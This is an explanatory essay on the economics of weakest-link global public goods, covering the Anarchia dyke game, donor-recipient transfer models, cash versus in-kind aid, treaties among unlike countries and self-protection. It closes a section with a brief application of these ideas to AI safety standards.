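# Helping the weakest contributors to global public goods: capacity building, transfers and the case of AI safety

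## What global public goods are and why the weakest contributor can set their level

A global public good benefits most of the world, its providers cannot easily withhold it from anyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A street lamp is a local public good. It lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, including neighbours who refused to help pay for it, and one walker's use of the light takes nothing from the next. The ozone layer is a global public good. When countries stop releasing the chemicals that destroy it, people everywhere are better protected from ultraviolet light, even in countries that continue to release them.

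Economists call these two properties non-excludability and non-rivalry, and few real goods have both fully. In *Global Public Goods*, a set of slides for the United Nations, the economist Todd Sandler (2023) therefore also includes goods that have them only partly, as long as the benefits affect a large part of the globe. His examples include curbing climate change, eradicating infectious diseases, scientific breakthroughs and common rules for transport. He counts the end of smallpox, the recovery of the ozone layer and the regulation of sea and air traffic as successes, and climate change and financial crises as failures.

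The usual explanation for the failures is free riding. A party that will enjoy the good anyway has a reason to let others pay for it. Arce and Sandler (2002), in *Regional Public Goods*, a study for the Swedish foreign ministry, use the example of Lake Victoria, which Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda share. If Kenya cleans the water and then asks its neighbours to contribute, it will collect little, because they already have the cleaner water. A country in Kenya's position tends to count only its own citizens' gain when deciding how much to clean, so the lake stays dirtier than the three countries together would want.

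### Sum, smallest or largest

The Lake Victoria story is based on the assumption that one country's cleaning can replace another's. Whether it can depends on the aggregation rule (Sandler's "aggregation technology"), which determines how individual contributions combine into the total level of the good. Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9.

| Aggregation rule | Level of the good | Whose extra unit raises it |
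|---|---|---|
| Summation: the sum of all contributions | 16 | Anyone's |
| Weakest-link: the smallest contribution | 2 | Only that of the country at 2 |
| Best-shot: the largest contribution | 9 | Only that of the country at 9 |

Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the summation rule, because a tonne cut in one country counts as much as a tonne cut in any other. A dyke is a weakest-link good, because water comes in at the lowest point. Sandler's example of a best-shot good is diverting a comet, where one successful mission protects everybody and a weaker second mission adds nothing.

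The rule also determines what a transfer can achieve. Suppose the country contributing 9 gives three units to the country contributing 2, and the recipient puts all of them into the good (a real recipient might not). The contributions are now 5, 5 and 6. The sum is still 16, so the transfer makes no difference to a summation good. The smallest contribution has risen from 2 to 5, which greatly improves a weakest-link good, while the largest has fallen from 9 to 6, which harms a best-shot good. Further help for the weakest-link good then achieves nothing unless it reaches both of the countries at 5.

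A strict minimum is an extreme case. Jack Hirshleifer, the economist who introduced the weakest-link and best-shot rules in 1983, described cases between the minimum and the sum in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985). He ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have zero, the result is the weakest-link rule. If the weights fall gradually as the contributions rise, the result is a weaker-link good, where the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still add something.

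### The dykes of Anarchia

Hirshleifer's original illustration, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, threatened by a rising sea. Each inhabitant can build a dyke. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dyke sets everyone's level of protection, and anyone who builds higher wastes the extra earth.

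In a two-person version of the island, A and B can each build or not build. Building costs 1. Each receives a benefit of 2 if both build and nothing otherwise. Brooks takes this game from a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **A does not build** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A does better to build, for 1 instead of 0. If B does not build, A does better to save the effort, for 0 instead of −1. The same holds for B. So the game has an equilibrium in which both build and another in which neither does: in either situation, nobody gains by changing course alone. (There is a third, in which each of them builds with probability one half.)

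The incentives are different for a summation good where contributing also costs 1 but each contribution gives both people a benefit of 0.8. If both contribute, each nets 0.6. If only B contributes, A nets 0.8, and if only A contributes, A loses 0.2. Each person does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the one where nobody contributes, even though both would be better off if both did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It doesn't arise on Anarchia because an islander who relies on the neighbour's dyke instead of building their own is flooded along with the neighbour.

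The islanders need confidence in each other. With the payoffs in the table, A should build only if the chance that B will build is at least one half. If A has ten neighbours who must all build and who decide independently, each has to be about 93 per cent likely to build before building is worthwhile for A. With as many neighbours as there are states in the world, the figure is above 99 per cent. The Hirshleifers thought it sensible to expect that the players would settle on building. That seems right for two people who can talk to each other, but it gets less obvious as the number grows.

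Experiments give some support to the optimistic view. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. However, their subjects moved in sequence, and someone who has already seen the other player's move has little need for trust. The result is therefore better evidence about the absence of free riding than about how strangers would fare if they acted simultaneously. In theoretical work, Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* finds that if each party knows only its own costs, even the best equilibrium among parties who start out alike is inefficient.

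### When the islanders differ

So far A and B have wanted the same thing. Now suppose they can choose how high to build their dykes, and A is more worried about flooding than B. When a dyke is h metres high, one more metre is worth 8 − h to A and 4 − h to B, and costs either of them h. A would then like a dyke of 4 metres and B one of 2. A gains nothing by building higher than B, so both build 2 metres.

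The two together would do better with 3 metres, the height at which the joint value of a little more dyke (12 minus twice the height) equals its joint cost (twice the height). In general, as Hirshleifer's corrected diagram shows, the equilibrium is the level the less demanding party wants, and the efficient level lies between the levels the two parties want. Going from 2 metres to 3 would leave B worse off by 1 and A better off by 3, so A could pay B to build the extra metre. If B shared A's preferences, each would want 4 metres, which would also be the best joint height. Brooks describes the opposite extreme, in which B cares so little about flooding that no dyke is worth the cost to B, and A gives up as well.

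Brooks himself thinks the island example does not support the theory that economists have built on it. A can build a wall across the middle of the island and stay dry while B floods. On a square island split in half, A then needs three lengths of dyke instead of two, which costs more, but A no longer depends on B. If B builds too, B can use A's inner wall, and the two end up with five lengths where a joint plan would need four. Brooks finds the same flaw in other standard examples. Wartime convoys, which are said to have sailed at the speed of their slowest ship, left a ship with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone because her speed kept her safe from submarines.

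He is probably right that few goods obey the strict minimum rule; many of the examples look more like weaker-link goods. But the weakest contributor can still matter. His inner wall gives the others an alternative to helping that contributor, which is to protect themselves, and the choice between the two depends on cost. Arce and Sandler find the same problem with agricultural pests. A country that screens nothing at its border can make its neighbours' screening meaningless, unless they also watch the borders they share with it. They can do that, as with the inner wall, but guarding the region's outer edge would be much cheaper.

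### Sandler's advice, and its catch

Sandler's slides draw a policy conclusion from the island example. Countries will supply a weakest-link good efficiently if they have the same tastes and the same GDP. Where they differ, he calls capacity building "essential". Capacity building is assistance that raises what the recipient can do, such as training, equipment, institutions and methods. Global institutions, a dominant country or partnerships can provide it. Since no two countries have quite the same tastes and income, this amounts in practice to a general recommendation to help.

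This advice also applies to only one kind of good. For summation goods, Sandler recommends grants and loans to support provision. He notes that merely moving income from one contributor to another does not change the total supply, because the recipient's extra contribution offsets the other country's cut. A more equal distribution of income helps the supply of weakest-link goods, but he expects the reverse for best-shot goods, because someone has to be rich enough to make the one big effort. *Global Public Goods*, a survey by Buchholz and Sandler (2021), treats the aggregation rule as one of four properties that influence whether a good needs intervention and in what form. The others are non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far the benefits spread.

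A country may build a low dyke because it can't afford a higher one or because it doesn't want one. Arce and Sandler also class labour standards and the regulation of international banks as weakest-link goods, and in both cases a government can gain from being the weakest link, because lax labour rules attract factories and lax capital rules protect the competitive position of the country's banks. Training and equipment would do little to change the policy of a government that has chosen a low standard, which would need a payment or pressure to raise it.

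Sandler himself identifies free riding among donors as a problem with this approach. When somebody raises the lowest dyke, everyone on the island is safer, whoever paid for the work. One donor's money works as well as another's, so the fund for helping the weakest is itself a summation good, and each donor has a reason to wait for the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma that the weakest-link rule removed among the builders therefore returns among the donors. Arce and Sandler add that recipients may do less themselves once they expect help, and that it can matter whether a donor sends money or does the work itself. For instance, during the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire, a few countries sent medical staff and the rest sent cash.

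All of this assumes that someone has matched the good to the right rule, which is difficult. Disease surveillance is the standard example of a weakest-link good. Arce and Sandler class it that way, as does Sandler in a later table, because the least reliable reports determine how well prepared everyone else is. Yet Sandler classes control of an outbreak's spread, such as Ebola's, as a weighted-sum good, meaning that countries' contributions add up but carry different weights. For a good of that kind, money should go where effort has the largest effect, which may not be the weakest country. One epidemic can therefore fall under two rules that lead to different advice. The line between the rules isn't sharp either, since Arce and Sandler put stopping the spread of a pest under weakest-link and limiting the spread of AIDS under weighted-sum. These classifications are judgements about how a good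 works, and people who judge differently will send the money to different places.

The question of when paying for the weakest contributor works now arises for AI safety too. One proposal is that leading AI developers and states should help lagging ones meet safety standards. This makes most sense if one careless developer can undo the caution of all the others, as one low dyke floods Anarchia, and if help would make that developer more careful. Whether AI safety meets these conditions is much less settled than the analogy suggests.

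## Models of one donor and one recipient: when paying for the other side benefits the donor

A rich country that sends money for a poorer neighbour's dyke can't be sure how much will go into the dyke, because the neighbour may prefer to spend part of it on food or schools. The donor also has less left for itself, and it has to raise its own dyke before the neighbour's extra height helps either country. So the poorer country clearly gains from the gift, but the donor gains only under certain conditions, which economists have worked out in two-country models.

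The models came out of a debate about foreign aid. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, describe how the end of the Cold War removed one motive for aid while doubts about its results weakened the moral motive. Goods such as disease control seemed to offer a new reason to give, because the donor would benefit too. According to World Bank figures cited in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007), the share of official development aid spent on such goods rose from 1.5 per cent in the 1970s to almost 8 per cent in 1999.

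### Why the contributions match

Lei and colleagues use a simple version of the model, which they built for a test with human subjects. Two countries have a total wealth of w between them. Each divides its own part between private consumption, c, and a contribution to the good. The level of the good, G, is the smaller of the two contributions. Each country's utility, a number for how well off it is, is

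u = A · c^(1−α) · G^α

The constant A only sets the scale. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much a country cares about the good compared with its own consumption. With this function, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, a country that pays 1 for each unit of the good wants to spend the share α of its wealth on it, however rich it is.

In an example with A = 10 and α = 2/3, a total wealth of 10 is split into 1.75 for the poor country and 8.25 for the rich country. The poor country wants to contribute two thirds of its wealth, or about 1.17. The rich country would like a level of 5.5, but contributing more than 1.17 would not raise the smaller contribution, so it also contributes 1.17 and consumes the remaining 7.08. In general, each country does best by contributing either as much as the other or α times its own wealth, whichever is less. The two contributions are therefore always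 equal, and neither can exceed α times the poor country's wealth.

The rich country's utility is then about 21.3 and the poor country's about 9.3. The rich country has plenty of consumption but very little of the good. At the margin, it would give up about 12 units of consumption for one more unit of G, but it cannot raise G by contributing more itself.

### Adding a transfer

We now add an earlier stage in which either country may give money to the other. This is an income transfer, so the recipient can spend it as it likes. The poor country has no reason to give anything. We can find out what the rich country will do by working backwards from the second stage. If the poor country has wealth y after the transfer and is still the poorer of the two, both will contribute αy.

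The recipient puts only two thirds of any extra money into the good, so the donor must give it 1.5 units of wealth to raise its contribution by one unit. The donor must also match that unit at home, which costs another 1. Another unit of the good therefore costs the donor 2.5, well below the 12 it would be willing to pay.

Jayaraman and Kanbur derive the same test for a much wider class of preferences. Suppose the recipient puts a share m of an extra unit of wealth into the good. A small transfer then benefits the donor if the donor would give up more than (1 + m)/m units of its own consumption for another unit of the good. This threshold is 2.5 when m is two thirds and 11 when m is one tenth, and it grows without limit as m approaches zero. The donor's gain therefore depends heavily on how the recipient spends extra wealth.

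The donor should keep giving until its willingness to pay has fallen to the price. After the transfer it consumes whatever is left of the total wealth once the recipient has y and the donor has contributed αy, that is, w − (1 + α)y. It chooses y to maximise its utility from this consumption and from a good of level αy. By the Cobb–Douglas property, it will devote the share α of w to the term (1 + α)y:

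(1 + α) · y = α · w, so y = [α/(1 + α)] · w

The donor gives only if the poor country starts with less than α/(1 + α) of the total wealth, and it then gives just enough to raise the poor country to that share. With α = 2/3, the threshold is 0.4, or 4 out of 10.

| Poor country starts with | Good without a transfer | Donor's best transfer | Good after it | Donor's utility | Recipient's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
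| 1 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.67 | 15.5 → 28.7 | 5.3 → 21.2 |
| 1.75 | 1.17 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 21.3 → 28.7 | 9.3 → 21.2 |
| 3.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.67 | 28.6 → 28.7 | 19.8 → 21.2 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 28.2 | 23.8 |

When the poor country starts with 1.75, a transfer of 2.25 more than doubles the good and makes both countries much better off. At 3.75, a transfer still benefits the donor, but so little that the cost of running an aid programme could easily cancel the gain. At 4.5, the donor would give up only about 1.7 units of consumption for another unit of the good, but the price is still 2.5. A gift of 0.1 would lower the donor's utility from 28.2 to 28.0, although the recipient would gain.

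A selfish donor also transfers less than would be best for the two countries together. In this example, their joint optimum is a good of 3.33, where one more unit is worth 2 to them combined, equal to the cost of supplying it on both sides. The donor's best transfer raises the good only to 2.67, because the donor ignores what the recipient gains.

The final outcome for both countries is the same in the first three rows. The donor tops the recipient up to 4, so if the recipient had started with one more unit, it would have received one unit less. This does no harm in a model where starting wealth is given, but a real government that expected such treatment would have less reason to build up its own resources.

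### Sending the good itself

The donor pays 2.5 for a unit of the good partly because the recipient spends a third of the money on other things. An obvious remedy is an in-kind transfer, in which the donor sends the good instead of the money. Lei and colleagues give the example of the United States' Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which sent medical teams to Asia in 2003 to help control SARS.

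In the example with wealths of 1.75 and 8.25, giving in kind has the same effect as giving cash. Suppose the donor supplies 2.25 units on the recipient's side before the recipient decides on its own contribution. The recipient is then in the same position as a country with a wealth of 4, and it wants a level of 2.67. The donor has already supplied 2.25 of that, so the recipient adds only 0.42 instead of the 1.17 it would have contributed without help, and it consumes the 0.75 it saves. The level of the good, both countries' consumption and both utilities are the same as with a cash transfer of 2.25. This result is called neutrality, and it holds here because the recipient can convert the in-kind gift into money by cutting its own contribution.

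The recipient can only do this while it has a contribution to cut. Suppose the recipient starts with 1 and the donor with 9. If the donor supplies 3 units on each side, it has 3 left to consume. The recipient would have wanted only two thirds of 4 (its own 1 plus the donor's 3), or 2.67, so it contributes nothing and consumes its 1. The donor's utility is 30, compared with 28.7 under the best income transfer, and the good stands at 3 instead of 2.67. The recipient's utility is 20.8, slightly less than the 21.2 it would have with cash, because it gets more of the good than it would have chosen.

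The point at which the donor switches to this policy follows from the same arithmetic. A donor that supplies both sides divides its wealth into three equal parts, so its utility is ten thirds of its wealth. That beats 28.7 once the donor has more than about 8.62, which leaves the poor country with less than about 1.38. The general cutoff, as a share of total wealth, is 1 − [2α/(1 + α)]^α. In the example there are therefore three ranges:

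- Above 4, the donor gives nothing in either form.
- Between about 1.38 and 4, neutrality holds, and the donor and the recipient share the cost of the recipient's side.
- Below about 1.38, a donor that can give in kind supplies the recipient's whole contribution.

The recipient also prefers the in-kind transfer to the best income transfer if it starts with between about 1.07 and 1.38. It would rather have the cash only if it starts with less than that. The in-kind transfer is an exception to a claim, which Brooks traces to the economist Simon Vicary, that a weakest-link good fails completely unless everyone contributes. The good does need a contribution on every side, but the same donor can make them all.

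### A more realistic value of α

No country spends two thirds of its wealth on disease control. The high α makes the numbers easy to follow, but it also makes the income transfer look better than it should, because a recipient that cares so much about the good spends most of the money on it. Lei and colleagues find that the neutral range exists only if α is above about 0.26, and α must be far lower than that for most real public goods.

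Suppose instead that each country would spend 1 per cent of its wealth on the good, and that the poor country has 10 out of a total of 100. Without help, the level of the good is 0.1. To raise it by one unit through income transfers, the donor would have to give 100 units of money, of which the recipient would spend 99 on other things. The threshold drops to just under 1 per cent of total wealth, so this recipient, with 10 per cent, gets no cash.

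An in-kind transfer, however, is still well worth making. The donor does best to supply 0.45 on each side, which raises the good from 0.1 to 0.45. The recipient stops contributing, but the donor loses only the recipient's earlier contribution of 0.1. With α at 1 per cent, in-kind help is worthwhile by the same equations whenever the recipient holds less than about 19 per cent of total wealth, compared with 1 per cent for cash.

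By this calculation, a selfish donor that wants to raise a weakest-link good will nearly always want to give equipment, staff or services. The calculation assumes that the donor can supply these things abroad as cheaply as at home and that the recipient lets it in, and either assumption can be wrong.

### What the theorists proved

Vicary published the basic result on transfers in 1990. His model has many contributors, and the one who wants the good least sets its level. Those who want more of it can pay into a fund, which gives money to those who want least. He showed that such payments need no generosity: in a phrase that Lei and colleagues quote, they "involve no altruism on the part of donors". He also proved a neutrality result. If someone redistributes income between those who pay into the fund and those who receive from it, in amounts smaller than their payments and receipts, they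 adjust what they pay and the level of the good stays the same. (Whether several donors will pay enough into a common fund is a separate problem.)

Jayaraman and Kanbur compared three aggregation rules. In their model the donor moves first and the recipient responds, since donors usually decide on aid before they see what recipients do. They proved that for a weakest-link good, an income transfer makes both countries better off under the condition on willingness to pay given above. The donor makes the transfer and also increases its own contribution, because each is useless without the other. For a best-shot good the donor transfers nothing and keeps its money for its own contribution.

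Sandler cites the result that a transfer between contributors to a summation good leaves the total unchanged. This also holds when the donor moves first, provided that both countries contribute at the same cost and the transfer is smaller than the donor's contribution. The donor is also indifferent between giving money and contributing more itself. Lei and colleagues credit Jayaraman and Kanbur with showing this indifference for weakest-link goods, but the 1999 working paper states it only for summation goods. Lei and colleagues' own derivation is better support for the weakest-link case, though it applies only within a limited range.

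When costs are unequal, the advice for summation goods changes completely. The donor should contribute directly and give no money if it can produce the good more cheaply, but send money and contribute nothing directly if the recipient can. Jayaraman and Kanbur's example of a cheaper recipient is Brazil, because the United States can hardly preserve the biodiversity of the Amazon basin without it. They conclude that self-interest supports conventional aid only when contributions add up and the recipient is the more efficient producer, or when the smaller contribution largely determines the level of the good.

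Jayaraman and Kanbur, like Sandler, classify different parts of the fight against a disease differently. They class vaccine research as probably a best-shot good, which the donor should carry out itself and share, and an immunisation programme as probably a weakest-link good, for which the donor should work on the recipient's "capacity and willingness" to carry it out. The distinction is useful, but their model includes only money and preferences, so it does not represent capacity or willingness directly.

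### Cash or kind when costs differ

Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, examine the choice between giving money and giving in kind. In their model, each of two countries can contribute on its own territory or on the other's. Any cash transfers are made first, and then both countries choose all their contributions simultaneously. Either each country contributes only at home, or one of them contributes in both places. In the second case, moderate changes in the distribution of wealth between the countries have no effect, but a cash transfer large enough to get both contributing only at home can make both better off.

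The running example shows why. Suppose again that the countries have 1.75 and 8.25, that α is 2/3, and that the recipient contributes nothing because it expects the donor to do everything. The donor supplies 2.75 on each side and consumes 2.75. Its utility is 27.5 and the recipient's is 23.7. Now suppose the donor gives the recipient the 2.75 in cash instead of spending it on the recipient's side. The recipient then has 4.5 and contributes 3, and the donor matches this. The donor's utility rises to 28.2 and the recipient's to 23.8. A donor that supplies both sides has to pay for two units to raise the good by one, so it provides less of the good. After the cash transfer, the recipient can pay for its own side, and the donor has to pay for only one unit.

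The advantage of cash disappears if the recipient is much less efficient. If the good costs the recipient twice as much to produce as it costs the donor, the 2.75 in cash leads to a contribution of only 1.5, and the utilities fall to 20.8 for the donor and 15 for the recipient. If the donor instead produces the good itself at its own lower cost, they stay at 27.5 and 23.7. Vicary and Sandler proved that with a large enough difference in costs, replacing in-kind help with cash no longer benefits both sides. In *Weakest-link public goods: giving in-kind or transferring money in a sequential game*, Sandler and Vicary (2001) found that when one country moves first, cash can still make both better off, but in-kind transfers can occur even when costs are equal.

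These papers take each country's costs as given, whereas capacity building is meant to lower them. Jayaraman and Kanbur mention that the recipient could be made a more efficient producer, but leave this out of their model. To add it to the example, suppose a training programme halves the recipient's cost, from 1 to 0.5. The recipient still spends 1.17 on the good, but this now buys 2.33 units, and the donor provides the same amount. Before paying for the programme, the donor has a utility of 31.8. The programme is therefore better for the donor than the best income transfer, which gave it a utility of 28.7, as long as the programme costs less than about 1.56. The recipient's private consumption doesn't rise, because a recipient with these preferences spends the same share of its income on the good at any price.

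The recipient would prefer the income transfer, which would raise its utility from 9.3 to 21.2, while the programme raises it only to 14.7. So a donor may offer training to a government that would much rather have the money, and may mistake its lack of enthusiasm for a lack of interest in the public good. The general direction of the result doesn't depend on this example. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find that lower costs for one contributor benefit all of them, even if each knows only its own costs.

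Jayaraman and Kanbur also point out that the donor in their model can't attach conditions to its money. A donor would get more from the transfer by tying it to spending on disease control, but would then need a contract and a believable penalty for breaking it. A donor that depends on the recipient's contribution may hurt itself by cutting off the aid, so self-interested aid has much the same enforcement problem as charitable aid.

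### If the countries don't play the best equilibrium

All the utilities after an income transfer depend on an assumption about which equilibrium the countries reach in the second stage. As on Anarchia, there is more than one. When the poor country has a wealth of 4, both countries may contribute 2.67, but they may also both contribute 2, or 1, or nothing. Lei and colleagues assume, as Hirshleifer and Vicary had, that countries never settle on an equilibrium if both prefer another.

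Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that players select the best equilibrium. They study weaker-link goods, which have a single equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and let the rule approach the strict minimum. For identical countries, the equilibrium generally approaches one that is worse than the best, though it should approach the best if that were the natural one. With α at 2/3 and a wealth of 5 each, two countries contribute 2.5 each instead of 3.33, and ten countries contribute 0.83 each. When all n countries contribute the same amount, an extra unit from one of them raises the good by only about one nth of a unit, so each has less reason to contribute as the group grows. Cornes and Hartley add that experiments have not supported selection of the best equilibrium either.

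If both countries go on contributing 1.17 after the transfer of 2.25 from a country with 8.25 to one with 1.75, the donor's utility falls from 21.3 to 18.7. The donor breaks even if the good rises to about 1.46, which takes roughly a fifth of the increase the model predicts. When the poor country starts with 3.75 and the donor gives 0.25, about 85 per cent of the predicted increase has to happen before the donor gains anything. A donor with serious doubts that the recipient will contribute as predicted can therefore still have reason to give to a very poor country, but not to one just below the threshold.

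In-kind transfers are much less exposed to this problem. If the donor with 8.25 provides 2.75 units on the recipient's side, the good can't fall below 2.75 whatever the recipient does, because the donor will want to match at least that much at home. This guarantees the donor a utility of 27.5. The best income transfer would give it 28.7, but only if the recipient contributes everything the model predicts. A donor that doubts the recipient therefore has good reason to choose the in-kind transfer and accept slightly lower utility, even in the range where the theory treats the two types of transfer as equivalent.

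## Models with several donors, reluctant recipients and alternatives to assistance

A single donor knows that if it doesn't pay, nobody will. In practice several countries gain when the weakest one does better, and each would rather keep its money and let the others help.

The example of Anarchia's dykes shows how large the loss from this can be. As before, A wants 4 metres, B wants 2, and A can pay B to build 3. Given the values and costs in that example, each islander's loss is the square of the difference, in metres, between the actual height and the height they want. B therefore loses 1 by building the third metre, and A gains 3.

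Suppose nine more islanders like A move in. The best joint height is the average of the heights all eleven want, which rises to about 3.8 metres. If the ten pay B voluntarily, however, the dyke will still be only 3 metres high. At that height, another centimetre is worth no more to any one donor than B would charge for it, so no donor will pay more, although the ten together would gain about ten times the price.

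The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, proves a general version of this for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. If only the total effort counts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all of it and the others free ride. Adding people with the same interests leaves the total unchanged, even though the efficient total rises. The outcome can be worse if they decide in turn, because someone who decides first can do nothing and leave the work to a person who cares less.

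Each of the ten donors would gain 3, which exceeds the whole bill of 1, so any of them would pay if sure that nobody else would. Their situation is therefore not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the bill were 5, no donor would pay it alone, although the ten would gain 30 between them. According to Bayer and Urpelainen's *Funding global public goods* (2013), the central finding of earlier research is that donors are hard to recruit except in unusual circumstances.

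### Agreements among unlike countries

Donors could try to solve the problem with a treaty. Most of the theory of such treaties concerns summation goods, but *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) extends it to weakest-link goods. In the paper's model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining, given what the other countries have decided.

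Without transfers, no stable agreement raises the good above the level that countries would reach anyway. Such an agreement would have to include the country that wants the least, which already has the level it wants and would only lose by joining. With transfers, as long as countries want different levels, at least one stable agreement raises the good and makes every country better off. Each member gets what it would get by leaving, plus a share of any surplus.

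Whether all countries will join depends on how their interests are distributed. The table compares three islands with four inhabitants each, using the same preferences as before. The heights that the inhabitants want average 6 metres on every island, so an agreement among all four would choose 6 metres.

| Heights wanted | Dyke without agreement | Total gain if all four agree | Surplus after paying everyone to stay | Highest dyke under a stable agreement |
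|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 (all four join) |
| 5, 5, 7, 7 | 5 | 4 | −0.4 | 5.7 (one 7 stays out) |
| 3, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 36 | −6.7 | 5 (two 7s stay out) |

On the first island, the keen inhabitant would get only 5 metres by leaving, because the other three want no more than that. Staying is worth 7 to this person, who can easily pay the others the 3 they lose. On the second island, if one of the two keen inhabitants leaves, the remaining three still agree on 5.7 metres. The one who leaves loses a third of a metre of dyke but saves the payment. Each of the two will therefore pay at most about 0.8 to stay, and their combined 1.6 is less than the 2 that the reluctant pair need.

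Caparrós and Finus draw the same conclusion for a much wider class of preferences. A full agreement is most likely to hold if most countries want similar levels of the good, just below the average, and one country wants far more. It is least likely to hold if one country wants far less than the rest. Caparrós and Finus also point out what the economist Scott Barrett calls the "paradox of cooperation", that agreement tends to achieve little under the distributions of preferences that make it easy. In one of their examples, an agreement among all four countries is stable, though one among the three least keen isn't. The full agreement raises the good from 8 to about 8.6 and the countries' total payoff by less than 0.5 per cent.

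The paradox may be less serious than it sounds. On the third island, where the full agreement fails, one keen inhabitant can still make a deal with the reluctant one. The dyke then rises from 3 metres to 5, which secures 32 of the possible gain of 36. The keen inhabitant who makes the deal pays at least 4, while the other two gain 12 each and pay nothing. A more likely reason for failure is that each of the three keen inhabitants waits for another to make the deal.

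These results also assume that countries always reach the best equilibrium available. If they don't, and an agreement helps them coordinate, even identical countries can gain from it, and countries that differ may stay in it without transfers.

### Recipients that cannot contribute and recipients that don't want to

For a weakest-link good, Varian finds that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the level. Its ratio can be low because its costs are high or because it has little interest in the good. A party may also contribute little because it has run out of money, which his model leaves out. Suppose three islanders have each built 2 metres of dyke. The first values protection as much as A and faces normal costs, but has no money left. The second also values it as much as A, but has costs three times as high. The third is B. The table shows how high each would build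 with two kinds of help, if nobody else's dyke were lower, and what a donor would have to pay to raise each dyke to 3 metres.

| Why the dyke is low | After a cash gift of 2.5 | After training that brings costs down to normal | Payment needed for 3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money left | 3 m | 2 m | 2.5, in advance |
| Costs three times normal | 2 m | 4 m | 2 |
| Little interest | 2 m | 2 m | 1 |

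The first islander puts the whole gift into the dyke. A loan would work too, since the extra metre is worth 5.5 to this islander and costs 2.5. The other two already had money to spare and had built as much as they wanted, so they will spend the gift on something else. With the Cobb–Douglas preferences used earlier, though, a richer country always wants a little more of the good, so cash has some effect even on a recipient with little interest in it. Training solves the second islander's problem completely, but B has nothing for training to correct, so payment to B has to depend on the result.

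B is also the cheapest of the three to pay, so an unwilling recipient needn't cost more than an incapable one. The donor must pay more if the recipient profits from its low standard, as a lax banking centre does, because the payment must also replace the lost business. The donor may also have to keep paying for as long as it wants the higher standard, whereas a successful training programme can end.

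### Looking weak and staying weak

A donor that sees only three dykes of 2 metres can't tell the islanders apart. B could claim to be like the second islander, collect 2 for the extra metre instead of 1, and keep the difference. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, mention this kind of misrepresentation as one reason they mostly consider identical countries.

Hidden costs reduce contributions even when there is no aid to compete for. A country that doesn't know the others' costs has to allow for the chance that one of them will contribute very little, so it contributes less itself. We can calculate the size of the effect from an example in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011). In one two-country version, the average level of the good is one third if each country knows only its own costs and one half if each knows both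 countries' costs.

They also find that the countries can solve this by telling each other their exact costs, and that honesty is an equilibrium. Everyone then contributes the amount that the country with the highest costs wants, which is no more than any other country wants. If the countries can report only whether their situation is favourable, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Honest reporting of exact costs also depends on there being no side payments, because a donor that gives more to countries with higher costs gives them a reason to exaggerate those costs.

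A recipient that expects help may also leave a real weakness uncorrected, which economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. *The Political Economy of Multilateral Aid Funds* (Simon and Valasek, 2016) models two donors, each of which cares about a different recipient. The recipients first decide how much to spend on reforms that make aid more effective, and the donors then hand out the money. When the donors give separately, each always spends its whole budget on its favourite, so neither recipient reforms.

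If the donors instead pool their budgets and bargain over the total, a recipient that reforms more receives a larger share. When each donor has a budget of 8 and they care equally about their recipients, both recipients reform enough to double the effectiveness of the aid. Each recipient still receives 8 but has spent 3 on reform, so the donors gain at the expense of the recipient governments. Pooling has a weaker effect if one donor cares more about its recipient than the other, and one donor may then prefer to stay out of the fund.

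This remedy may not work well for a weakest-link good. The fund puts pressure on a recipient to reform because the money could do some good elsewhere. But if the recipient that refuses to reform has the lowest dyke, giving its share to a neighbour achieves nothing, so the threat to do so isn't credible. Kanbur and Sandler propose a common pool for poor countries that have good policies and are reducing corruption, a condition that might exclude some of the weakest links. Sensibly, they want rich countries to pay for international public goods separately.

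### Ways round the weakest link

The weakest contributor's bargaining power depends on the others having no other way to protect themselves. The inner wall that Brooks proposes gives A such a way, and we can add its cost to the example. With three lengths of dyke instead of two, each extra bit of height costs A half as much again, and A would build the ring 3.2 metres high. Subtracting A's costs from the value of the protection gives the following payoffs for A:

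- 12 if A accepts B's dyke of 2 metres
- 12.8 if A builds the inner wall
- 14 if A pays B to build 3 metres

Assistance is the better choice for A here, but the wall is better if B wants less than about 1.5 metres. Having more weak neighbours can also favour the wall. A has to pay every neighbour, because any dyke left low will let in the sea, whereas one wall may protect A from all of them. If the wall's cost stays the same, the two options are equally good for A when there are four neighbours like B, and the wall is better when there are five. If B refuses to contribute anything, A would have to pay for four lengths of dyke to protect the island but only three to protect A's own half.

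Self-protection also has the advantage that most of the benefit goes to whoever pays for it. Donors that can't agree on how to share the cost of helping B may therefore each protect themselves instead, even if helping B would be cheaper for the group.

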